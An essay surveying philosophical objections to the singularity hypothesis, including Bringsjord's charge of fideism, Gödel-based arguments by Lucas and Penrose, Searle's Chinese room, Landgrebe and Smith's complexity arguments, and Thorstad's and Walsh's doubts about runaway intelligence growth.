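In a related 2012 paper, Bringsjord called belief in the singularity "logically brittle" and used the theory of computation more ambitiously. His main argument, as Chalmers summarises it in his reply to commentators, is that Turing-level machines can never create machines above the Turing level, so a series of designs that starts with ordinary AI can never reach superintelligence. A second argument is that humans are above the Turing level and AI cannot be.

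Chalmers replies that a machine's computational class doesn't determine its intelligence. If people are Turing-level systems, the whole range from mice to apes to Einstein lies within the Turing level, and nobody has given a reason to think Einstein was near the top. A superintelligence could therefore be an ordinary program. He also thinks the theorem rules out much less than Bringsjord supposes, because it covers only creation by internal calculation and digital signals. An AI that could observe and manipulate physical things might discover natural processes that no Turing machine can compute, if any exist, and direct the assembly of a machine that uses them.

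On the second argument, Chalmers sees little reason to think that people are above the Turing level. If they are, natural processes in the brain must be responsible, and he sees no obvious reason why engineers could not use the same processes. This seems to me the best answer to anyone who thinks human-level AI is impossible, but it does little to support a forecast of when it will arrive. If intelligence did depend on physical processes that nobody has identified, decades of progress in ordinary software would have gone into the wrong kind of machine, and parity with humans could be centuries away.

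### Toddlers and novice programmers

Bringsjord and colleagues also had a more concrete reason for doubting the first premise. They wrote in 2012 that any sharp toddler was far better at conversation than any computer, and that computers did no better at formal tasks that ought to have suited them. Their example was automatic programming, in which a machine receives the mathematical definition of a function from whole numbers to whole numbers and must produce a program that computes it. They wrote that no machine could do this for arbitrary functions, even ones simple enough for an introductory course, such as the sum of all prime numbers up to n.

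If "arbitrary" includes every function, the test is impossible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* explains, there are more real numbers than programs, so there must be numbers that no program computes. The same is true of functions, and some of the uncomputable ones have short definitions, such as the function that gives 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't. A fair version of the test would use functions that students can program.

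In the other reply, Vinge thought that the computers of 2012 could already do this about as well as people, and asked to hear more. By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, work far harder than first-year exercises. Vinge also remarked that people call milestones trivial only after machines have passed them. The three critics deserve some credit for naming their milestone in advance.

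They doubted that the first premise was probable. They traced the computational view of the mind back to Aristotle and noted that, more than two thousand years later, machines still could not program as well as a mediocre novice, even though hardware had become much faster than the brain. They conceded that this "isn't much of an argument". It was already weak when they made it, because electronic computers had existed for less than a century of that time.

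### What would make a superintelligence more intelligent

Bringsjord and colleagues' more principled objection is that anyone who thinks machines will probably exceed human intelligence must know what the difference consists in. They searched the writings of believers for "even an atom of an account" of it and found none. In their view, greater speed doesn't count. They wouldn't be especially impressed if aliens landed and played perfect chess by running a known algorithm on very fast hardware. They also wouldn't call a system ultraintelligent just because it could coordinate every vehicle on the planet. In Mind Matters' *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord* (2022), Bringsjord attributed predictions based on hardware speed to "some kind of hardware fetish", arguing that the hard part is working out which processes to run.

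The critics want believers to name functions that superintelligent machines could compute and people could not. This is the wrong demand because, with unlimited time and paper, an average physics student could carry out any algorithm that Einstein could, so by this standard the two would be equally intelligent. Chalmers's point about computational class also applies here, since the differences in intelligence that people care about may all lie within a single class.

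Vinge agrees that the software of 2012, running very fast, would be an absurd candidate for superintelligence. But if a program could pass an extended version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by questioning it, the same program running much faster would be weakly superhuman in his sense. He considers this goal as specific as the Turing test itself. He thinks it is harder to accept that a mind equivalent to a human one could run on a computer at all.

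Genewein and colleagues have since proposed an even more specific standard, which compares a superintelligence with a large team of experts. Bringsjord and his co-authors could object that neither account describes a better kind of mind. But a forecast has to state only what machines will be able to do, not how they will do it.

### Planning for something without believing in it

Vinge isn't much troubled by the accusation of faith. He thinks pure rationalism is of little use outside mathematics. Scientists do better by combining reasoning with experiments that disprove as much as possible as quickly as possible, but this is rarely possible when predicting future technology. Planners should therefore consider a variety of scenarios and watch for symptoms and benchmarks that bear on them. He thinks it is fine that some of the people involved will act on faith. With less faith, entrepreneurs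 would fail less often, but the world would lose or postpone many inventions.

The charge doesn't apply to scenario planning, because planning for an event doesn't require believing that it will happen. A city can build defences against a flood that its engineers think unlikely. Chalmers similarly argues that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. This is a good reason to pay attention to the singularity, but it doesn't answer the 2012 charge, which was against believing that the singularity will happen.

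In a footnote, the three critics set aside a kind of fideism that relies on high stakes. Pascal's wager is an example: it argues that people should believe in God because they might lose infinitely much if they don't. High stakes can make an unlikely event worth preparing for without making it any more likely. Someone who moves from believing that we should prepare for an event to believing that it will happen holds the second belief on faith.

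### The comparison with religion

Other critics compared believers' expectations to religious doctrine. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in another chapter of the 2012 volume, examined what she calls techno-supernaturalism, the expectation that people will live forever as software. She discusses Kurzweil, Bostrom, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler. Bostrom wrote of a posthuman joy beyond imagination, much as the medieval rabbi Moses Maimonides described a world to come where souls without bodies enjoy a bliss that nobody on earth can comprehend. Moravec and Tipler expect superintelligent machines to resurrect the dead by simulating them.

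Proudfoot also looks for faith in the reasoning. Kurzweil holds that a person is a pattern of information, so a copy of the pattern should be the same person. He admits that a copy made while he was still alive would not be him. This contradicts the theory, yet he keeps the theory as his "personal philosophy". Proudfoot compares this with Voltaire's definition of faith as believing what appears to our understanding to be false. She also asks why superintelligent machines would bother to resurrect anyone, and argues that the usual answers attribute human motives to the machines.

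These are serious problems for digital immortality, but machines could far surpass people even if no human mind were preserved. Proudfoot challenges the forecast itself when she observes that many predictions of human-level AI rest only on the growth of computing power. Moore's projections were about chips and give no reason to expect machine thought to improve at the same rate.

The religious studies scholar Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, traces similar ideas to ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, such as the Book of Revelation. In those texts, as in the books of Moravec and Kurzweil, people suffer from the limits of their bodies, and an inevitable transformation will soon bring a new world where they will live forever in better bodies. Geraci finds a different pattern in Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist traditions allow technological objects to be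 sacred, and Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced their first robots. He takes this as evidence that a culture's religion affects how its people receive technology.

Geraci also documents the influence of these books. In his survey, 30% of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one of them, and a 2007 report by a committee of the US Congress discussed the singularity. He deliberately sets aside whether the predictions are accurate. Geraci and Robinson later described advocates of uploading as having "engaged in religious work", which likewise describes what the advocates are doing.

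Proudfoot acknowledges that resembling a religion doesn't make a claim false. She suggests that the singularity may serve as a therapy for the fear of death, and adds in a footnote that this no more refutes the idea than it refutes religion. Francis Heylighen, who replied to her in the same volume, thinks it obvious that the religious vision directly inspired the technological one. Even if he is right, a forecast with a religious origin can still be supported by good evidence, and checking that evidence is the way to assess it.

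The origin of a belief still matters in a limited way, because if people would find an idea attractive whatever the evidence, the number of believers and the strength of their conviction are poor evidence that it is true. The comparison with faith fits some writers much better than others. Kurzweil promises immortality and treats the singularity as inevitable, while Chalmers allows that a war, or a decision not to proceed, could prevent it.

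### How much of the charge survives

Parity, the first premise, has gained the most support since 2012. Bringsjord and colleagues argued against it on the grounds that machines could not converse like a toddler or program like a novice, but machines can now do both. They also asked what anyone could perceive that gave reason to expect human-level AI, and answered "Nothing". AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code, which is such a reason. This doesn't establish parity, because a system can program well and still lack other human skills. But it makes the premise at least probable on Chisholm's scale, so people no longer need faith to accept it. The remaining argument against it relies on hypercomputation, for which there is little evidence.

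The leap to superintelligence is less secure. AI systems that write code for AI laboratories already take part in designing machines, as Good's argument requires. But they could write nearly all of that code without each generation becoming better at designing the next. Chalmers's argument rules this out only by assuming the proportionality thesis. If that thesis is still an open question, it is roughly counterbalanced on Chisholm's scale, and the argument is too, by the weakest-link rule. Anyone who is confident of superintelligence based on that argument alone believes more than it supports. Someone who relies instead on running enormous numbers of human-level systems has a different argument, which the 2012 chapter doesn't address.

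The three authors hardly discussed speed, but their charge applies best to the claim about speed. The share of code that AI writes doesn't determine how long the leap would take, because a laboratory may still have to wait for experiments and chips. A forecast that the leap would take months therefore rests on an assumption about the growth curve. Thorstad objects that the thesis rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". This is a better version of the 2012 charge because it identifies the unsupported premises without accusing anyone of abandoning reason.

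*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change what AI can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety. People can hold that milder view without faith. The word "fideist" comes closest to fitting those who expect an intelligence explosion within months but cannot explain why research would speed up that much.

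## The objection that machines cannot match human thought in principle

Bringsjord and his co-authors argued only that nobody has shown that machines can match human thought. Other philosophers have tried to show that machines can't, but they mean different things by "match". Some argue that a machine could never do certain things that people do, such as hold an open-ended conversation. If they are right, the parity claim is false, at least for those tasks. Others argue that a machine could do everything a person does without understanding or feeling anything. Even if they are right, the forecast is unaffected, because a machine could still design better machines without understanding them.

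### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

A formal system is a fixed set of assumptions together with rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if nobody can derive a contradiction in it. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes simple arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine:

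1. A machine applies definite rules to definite assumptions, so the arithmetical truths it can establish are the theorems of some formal system.
2. For any such system, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not provable in the system".
3. A consistent system can't prove that sentence, because a proof would make it false. The sentence is therefore unprovable, which makes it true.
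4. So the machine can't establish the sentence, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that it is true.
5. The person's mind can do something that the machine can't, so it isn't that machine. The same reasoning applies to any other machine.

An engineer could add the unprovable sentence to the machine's assumptions, but the resulting machine would have its own unprovable sentence. Lucas points out that even a machine with a rule for adding infinitely many such sentences could not prove another one.

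The weak point is step 4. Gödel's reasoning establishes that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person also has to know that the system is consistent. When the system describes the person's own mind, this means knowing that their mathematical thinking contains no contradiction. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so if people are machines, they can't prove theirs either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas before the paper came out.

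Lucas replies that people treat their contradictions as mistakes and withdraw them, whereas an inconsistent system can prove anything. He adds that people can give informal arguments for their own consistency, and that they have to assume it to think. But an assumption people have to make can still be false. Lucas himself mentions that naive set theory, which was part of common-sense thinking, turned out to be inconsistent.

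The philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected that constructing a system's Gödel sentence takes detailed knowledge of the system, and that a system describing a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to grasp. Lucas answered that computers and other mathematicians could help.

In 1994 the physicist Roger Penrose published a revised argument that starts by assuming that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so she knows that F is sound. She also knows that F stays sound if she adds the assumption that she is F, so she can see that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true. But the enlarged system can't prove its own Gödel sentence, even though it is also assumed to capture her reasoning. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that no such F exists.

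Chalmers blames the contradiction on a different assumption, that the mathematician knows her own reasoning to be sound. McDermott gives a historical reason to doubt that anyone knows this. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem about colouring maps in 1879, and Percy Heawood showed that the proof was wrong eleven years later. Penrose distinguishes such correctable mistakes from truths that mathematicians find "unassailable", but a mathematician who accepted Kempe's proof in 1885 would have had trouble telling which of these it was.

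Gödel was more cautious, saying in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), a paper in the tradition of Gödel and Turing, explicitly does not try to separate AI from human reasoning. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) goes further against Lucas, arguing that Gödel's formula for consistency demands more than consistency requires, and that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency in the sense that the mathematician David Hilbert intended. But the formula itself remains unprovable, so critics of Lucas still need Putnam's objection.

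Lucas claims only a very small limit on what machines can do. He expected them to outdo people in many respects, and he admitted that the question they cannot answer is "rather niggling, even trivial". He was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. He allowed that a complicated enough construction of valves and relays might answer the Gödel question correctly, but he would then say that its builder had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine. A forecaster could accept this definition and keep the same dates, but predict artificial minds instead of intelligent machines.

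In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Bishop proposes a much larger limit, taking Penrose's argument to show that computers lack mathematical and creative insight. If solving hard problems required that insight, machines would not be solving them, but in 2026 AI proved several famous open conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that these proofs give people no insight or understanding, and they would keep the word "proof" for arguments that do. That may be a good reason for mathematicians to be disappointed, but it concerns what people learn from the result, and machines have still passed the proposed limit on performance.

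### Know-how that nobody has written down

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and one of the earliest critics of AI, argued that most human skill is know-how that people can't state as rules. An experienced driver slows down for a wet bend without consulting a rule, and probably couldn't write one that covered every bend. The AI programs that Dreyfus first criticised in the 1960s followed rules written by programmers. He concluded that adding more rules would never produce ordinary competence, however impressive the early results looked. Bishop cites Dreyfus's term for the mistake of expecting otherwise, the "first step fallacy". It is like expecting a monkey to reach the moon by climbing trees because its first climb brought it slightly closer.

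Dreyfus was largely right about those programs. His argument doesn't apply as easily to machine learning, in which engineers supply examples and a procedure for adjusting the system until its outputs improve. Nobody writes the rules for recognising a face or continuing a paragraph, and the engineers usually can't say what rules the finished system has learned. The computer still follows written rules when it does the arithmetic, but Dreyfus's objection was about rules for the skill itself, which he thought nobody could write.

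His argument does bear on the forecast, since it is about what machines can do. Machines have passed the limit in language and image recognition, where people have recorded enormous numbers of examples. The argument is stronger where few recordings exist. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) describe a "practical intelligence" that operates below consciousness and supports the rest of human thought. They think machines can never acquire it because no relevant training data could ever be available. That claim is too strong, since a robot can produce its own data by trying things and recording what happens. But a scientist's sense of which experiment is worth running is also partly know-how, and few scientists write down how they choose.

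### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle asks us to imagine a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules for responding to Chinese characters with others. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person follows the rules and passes out answers that any Chinese speaker would find sensible, without understanding a word of the conversation. A computer running those rules as a program would do nothing that the person doesn't do, so Searle concludes that it wouldn't understand either. In his view, manipulating symbols according to rules isn't enough to give them meaning.

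A common reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the instructions, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the instructions, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers have argued about this since 1980, but a forecaster doesn't have to take a side, because Searle assumes that the answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's. If someone passed in a question about engineering and got back the design of a better computer chip, the chip would work whether or not anything in the room understood the design.

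Bishop adds his own argument about consciousness, called "Dancing with Pixies". He argues that if running a program were enough to produce conscious sensation, sensation would be everywhere, because one can match the successive states of a running program to those of any physical object. His cup of tea would then be conscious. He finds this absurd and concludes that no program is conscious just because it runs.

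Bishop infers from these arguments and Penrose's that a person working with a future AI will always be more powerful than the AI alone, and that there will therefore be no singularity. This doesn't follow from Searle's argument or the one about pixies, which concern understanding and sensation and give no reason to think that a person would improve the AI's results. A chess player who understands the game and enjoys it can still make a strong chess program play worse by overruling its moves.

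Landgrebe and Smith (2023) argue in *Why machines do not understand*, among other things, that machines will never have a will or consciousness because nobody can model these mathematically. But a machine without a will could still carry out research that someone had asked it to do.

### Complex systems and imperfect models

The main argument of Landgrebe and Smith's *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) threatens the parity claim. They set consciousness aside and asked only whether machines could interpret complex texts and converse. They saw themselves as going "one step further" than Searle because they denied that a machine could even imitate human conversation. A machine with general intelligence would need to converse about an open-ended range of topics without requiring special effort from the people talking to it.

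They listed three obstacles that they called insurmountable. First, dialogue doesn't meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model, partly because each remark can depend on much more than the one before it. Second, human conversation varies so much that nobody could collect enough examples to train a machine. Third, people leave much of what they mean unspoken, so a machine can't recover it from their words. They thought these obstacles might keep machines from doing even office work. A machine could process insurance claims with no more errors than people make, they wrote, only if it understood exactly what the documents mean.

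Machines have since passed this limit on conversation. People now talk with language models about nearly anything in ordinary language, and the models learned to do this largely from recorded text, which Landgrebe and Smith had said could never be enough. They could still point out that they had ruled out mastery of dialogue "in its full generality", and that language models sometimes misread what people want. But people also misread one another, so occasional misreadings don't rule out parity.

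In their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith extended the argument from dialogue to intelligence as a whole. As Rapaport (2024) sets it out in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, they argue that human-level intelligence can be engineered only by emulating the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. The brain is a complex system, and they hold that such models of complex systems are impossible, so human-level AI and the singularity are impossible too. They compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine.

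Their 2026 essay explains the impossibility in terms of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history is the same as the average over all possible histories. The essay borrows a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a gambler who wins half the time loses about 5% a round, because one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. After 100 rounds, average wealth has grown about 130-fold because a few gamblers were very lucky, while the typical gambler has about half a percent of the original stake left.

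Training a machine learning system reduces its average error on past examples. Statistical theory guarantees a similar error on new examples only if they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing in ways that break this condition, so good results in training do not guarantee good performance later.

But the absence of a guarantee doesn't show that the system will fail. People also learn from a past that differs from the future, and they have no guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the brain can respond adequately to new situations without any preparation, which is what they mean by intelligence. They are strict materialists, so they must accept that some physical process in the brain does this. They would need to show that no process in a trained machine could do the same. Instead, they argue that nobody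 could obtain a model of the brain.

They use the same point against the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system. They regard the principle as unproven and say that, even if it is true, a simulation would have to start from the state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, which no one can measure. That is a serious objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but Chalmers's emulation argument needs only enough detail to reproduce the brain's behaviour. They also object that a perfect simulation of one brain couldn't predict an open environment, but a brain can't do that either. A working simulation of a good physicist would do physics about as well as the physicist, which is all that parity requires.

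Rapaport, who works at the same university as Smith, separates two meanings of "cannot". It may mean that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems, or that no method for doing so could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert that no method could ever exist but offer evidence only that nobody has one now. They have no proof comparable to Turing's that no program can solve the halting problem, though they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary revolution in mathematics would come. Rapaport replies that nobody before Newton and Leibniz could have foreseen calculus. He also notes that the experts on complex systems whom Landgrebe and Smith cite call such systems "algorithmic" and believe science can understand them.

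Rapaport's more important reply is that AI may not need a perfect model. It has to produce behaviour within the human range, and it doesn't have to copy a brain to do so. Human drivers have accidents, so a self-driving car needs a better overall safety record than theirs, not a mathematical proof of safety. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that machines with inadequate models of language would miss puns and answer urgent cries for help with routine questions. Rapaport points out that people do these things too, and that a machine that missed puns might still rule the world. He thinks imperfection may even be necessary, because a mind that tried to take in every detail around it would never act.

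This seems right, and one of Landgrebe and Smith's own examples supports it. In 2023 they compared the most that a machine can achieve to a weather forecast, which only partly emulates the weather. Weather is a complex system in their sense, but airlines and farmers rely on imperfect forecasts of it every day. Whether a partial model is good enough depends on the job, so the parity claim has to be tested one task at a time.

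Landgrebe and Smith doubt that the existing tests are any good. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that several developers' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Memorisation makes scores too high, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which makes scores too low. Landgrebe and Smith accept that such audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence but are not evidence that it is impossible.

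Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail tests that use constantly renewed material, because machines can't cope with sequences of text that are absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, since most long questions that people type are new. The prediction is more interesting as a claim about problems unlike anything in the training data. AI's proofs of open conjectures count against that version, because there was no published solution to memorise. However, mathematics has fixed rules, and the prediction is harder to dismiss for the situations that mainly concern Landgrebe and Smith, in which the rules keep changing.

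### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kelly (2017) argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but it is much worse than a person at most other things. Kelly doesn't deny that machines will exceed people at many things, and he expects AI to produce many kinds of minds, each better than ours in some ways and worse in others.

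He is right that there is no agreed scale of intelligence, but a comparison doesn't always need one. If one student gets higher marks than another in every subject, we can rank them without deciding how to weigh French against chemistry. A forecaster can likewise replace "smarter than humans" with a task list like the one for parity, and predict when machines will do each task better than the best people. Chalmers's argument doesn't need a single scale either.

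The most important items on the list for the singularity thesis are the tasks that make up AI research, such as choosing a question, writing the code, designing an experiment, noticing when a result is wrong and deciding what to try next. Machines that did all of these better than the best researchers would meet the main requirement of Good's argument, even if they were very bad at unrelated tasks such as telling jokes. The list could also include research in other fields, such as physics and medicine, to cover the consequences people expect from a superintelligence.

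Kelly predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares this with physical work, where machines as a class outperform people, but no single machine can do everything an average person does. This comparison supports the singularity thesis more than it supports his objection, because industrialisation transformed the world without any such machine, and a collection of specialised AI systems could transform research in the same way. Kelly also argues that a general-purpose mind can't beat specialised ones at their own tasks, because every design involves trade-offs. Even if this is true, a general system can use a specialised program for calculations, as people do.

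Whoever writes the list will be tempted to include tasks with clear instructions and easily marked answers, at which machines tend to do well, and to leave out vaguer ones such as deciding which problems matter. The list also doesn't show who is smarter overall if machines are better at 90% of the tasks and worse at the rest. Kelly's objection holds for mixed results like this, which are usual when skills are uneven.

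Logan and Braga (2020), in the collection *AI and the Singularity*, give a different list of nineteen features of human intelligence that they believe computers can't duplicate, including curiosity, imagination, intuition, joy, values, wisdom, judgment and humor. They argue that computers can't have these because computers have no sense of self and no goals of their own. They admit that their choice of features is subjective. They also worry that enthusiasts for the singularity will persuade people to lower the standard for human intelligence until machines can meet it.

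The nineteen features include both experiences and abilities. Joy and pleasure are experiences, and a machine might do excellent research without them. Judgment and imagination affect the quality of someone's work, so a machine that lacked them entirely should do visibly worse at tasks that need them. Curiosity could belong in either group, depending on whether it means a feeling or a habit of investigating surprising results. Logan and Braga don't separate the two groups, so they infer limits on what machines can achieve from what machines can't feel. They conclude that AI guided by people will always be more productive than AI on its own.

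Their best evidence for this comes from astronomy. A detector in Hanford, Washington, picked up what looked like gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars. The automated software reported nothing from the other two detectors, in Louisiana and Italy, so the signal looked like a fault. The physicist Reed Essick went through the Louisiana data and found the signal, which the software had rejected because of a glitch. The Italian detector had been in a blind spot. Without Essick, the team might have missed the first observation of its kind.

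The story shows that this software needed a person to check it, but not that all future software will. Essick suspected that the software had discarded something real, and he looked for it. A forecaster can add that task to the list and test whether machines do it as well as he did.

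## The objection that intelligence would not grow fast enough

Some critics expect machines to become better scientists than people but still reject the singularity. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) predicted that AI would exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but argued that its intelligence would not then grow at a runaway pace. Thorstad makes the fullest case of this kind.

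He gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence would grow far beyond the human level at an accelerating pace:

- Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find as research goes on.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
- Growth runs into physical limits, such as shortages of energy.
- Performance rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

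### The burden of proof

Thorstad thinks sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim, meaning one that is improbable before anyone considers the specific evidence for it. Its defenders therefore need strong evidence, and it isn't enough to show that the growth is physically possible or that a few considerations favour it. Until they produce that evidence, he thinks people should give the thesis little credence.

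This argument depends heavily on the starting probability. Suppose someone gives the thesis a 1% chance and then finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the thesis is true as if it is false. The chance rises to about 9%. For someone who started at 10%, the same evidence raises it to about 53%.

People disagree about the starting probability because they compare the thesis with different things. Most growth processes in nature level off, which suggests a low probability. A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, instead compares the thesis with the world economy, citing a 2020 analysis by David Roodman that suggests economic growth has been hyperbolic over the long run. If that pattern continued, a very large increase in machine intelligence would be "kind of boring rather than extraordinary".

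Neither comparison is obviously the right one, so the burden-of-proof argument is a better reason to be less confident in the thesis than to reject it. Thorstad also writes that the falsity of the thesis "should be uncontroversial". This claim needs its own evidence, because it is much stronger than saying that the thesis's defenders have argued badly.

### The population that was due to become infinite in 2026

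In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve's end date passed a few weeks ago. They knew that many populations, such as fruit flies in milk bottles, follow an S-curve because crowding slows growth. But they argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural hazards and might grow faster still.

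If the growth rate rises with the size of the population, the result is a hyperbola. Their best fit, where t is the year, was:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

In the formula, population becomes infinite late in 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years. Each doubling of the population takes about half of the time remaining before that date. The fit was close, with a typical error of about 7%, and the formula would have given the date to within 30 years if applied in Napoleon's time. The table compares the formula's values with the actual population. The 2026 population is from TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

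| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual, approximate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

The formula did well for decades, and its accuracy began to falter only around 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern (interviewed in Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). But the population growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). In 1993 the formula implied growth of 2.9% a year, about twice the real rate, although its total was still nearly right. Anyone who checked only the total would have missed the change for about thirty years. The same could happen with AI, so forecasters should watch doubling times as well as levels.

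Population growth stopped accelerating because people chose to have fewer children, not because they ran out of food or space. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for this choice. In Chalmers's terms, it was a motivational defeater.

That criticism is slightly unfair to the 1960 paper. The date applied only if growth continued as before, and the exact day, 13 November, was von Foerster's birthday. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that he never believed in the date and expected some kind of limit to intervene. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that a stable population would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. According to Shendruk, the rate has since fallen by roughly that much.

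Thorstad uses the example to show that rapid growth often slows. He cites Theodore Modis, who warned in 2012 that people who extend accelerating trends tend to neglect how likely those trends are to flatten into S-curves. The warning is sound, but it doesn't establish where growth would level off. If machine intelligence followed an S-curve but levelled off at fifty times the human level, the leap claim would still be true. Critics who use the S-curve as an objection to superintelligence therefore have to give a reason to expect a low ceiling.

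Population history can also support the thesis. The blog post *1960* (Alexander, 2019) describes a loop in which more people produced more technology, which supported more people. The loop weakened when population growth slowed, because the supply of new researchers depended on it. AI might restart the loop by letting people turn money directly into researchers, whose numbers wouldn't depend on the birth rate. But the loop would still fail if another step stopped keeping up, as the birth rate did.

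### Turing and the Library of Congress

Chalmers and Bostrom both offered evidence that growth would be fast, and Thorstad examines it in detail. Chalmers cited the contrast between Turing and an average person as evidence that small differences in ability lead to large differences in what people design.

Thorstad replies that this is a single early case. A critic can accept that gains in ability brought large benefits in the 1940s and still expect them to bring smaller ones after many rounds of self-improvement.

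The example also confuses intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they didn't invent the computer. Chalmers could answer that his argument works equally well if it is about design skill throughout. Thorstad thinks the example would still fail, because it isn't clear that the machines Turing designed could design anything themselves, and because the gap in design skill between Turing and an average person may have been enormous. If it was, the large difference in what they could design is no evidence for an explosion. These objections seem decisive against the example, though they leave open whether the proportionality thesis is true.

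Bostrom gave more reasons to expect fast growth, and Thorstad accepts that several of the improvements he described may happen. If engineers managed to emulate a human brain, they could probably make some quick improvements, such as simplifying the simulation so that it ran faster. They could also give a system more to read, up to the whole Library of Congress, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad objects that none of this shows that the improvements would be large enough, or continue for long enough, to produce an explosion. He notes that humanity already has the contents of the Library of Congress and has made only limited gains from them.

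This last reply is slightly hasty, because no single person has read the whole library. Language models have since learned from far more text than anyone could read. They gained a great deal from it, as Bostrom expected, but did not suddenly become superintelligent, which supports Thorstad's doubt.

Bostrom also suggested that a single clever insight about software might be enough, or that a system might pass a threshold at which its own reasoning became the main source of its improvement. Thorstad thinks these suggestions restate the hope behind the thesis, because Bostrom gives no evidence that either is likely.

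### Walsh's arguments and Yampolskiy's answers

Walsh offers six arguments against runaway growth. Yampolskiy answered all six in 2017, though he had published very similar objections a year earlier.

Walsh uses Vinge's example of a dog to argue that speed alone doesn't bring intelligence, since a faster dog still won't play chess. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has run the experiment. He compares the dog to an old Intel 286 processor, which is too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if it ran faster. The comparison assumes that the dog's brain already contains the right program, which is the point in dispute. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) argues more convincingly that the possibility of emulating human brains undermines Walsh's argument. Once machines have reached the human level, the relevant question is how much a faster researcher could do, which the dog example doesn't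 address.

Walsh also objects to treating human intelligence as a tipping point. Human intelligence is one region of a spectrum that runs from cockroaches upwards, and he sees no reason why runaway growth should begin just above it. Yampolskiy answers with the Church–Turing thesis, which on his reading makes human intelligence equivalent to a universal computer. This doesn't help much, because a laptop is also a universal computer, apart from its limited memory, and it shows no sign of runaway growth. A defender would do better to point out that people are the only creatures that do AI research. Walsh anticipates this reply and says it assumes, without proof, that people are clever enough to build a machine that can start the process.

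He thinks one of the strongest objections is that being good at a task is different from being able to improve one's ability to do it. By 2016, neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this had done nothing to improve their learning algorithms, which people still had to improve. People also find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to become better at learning in general.

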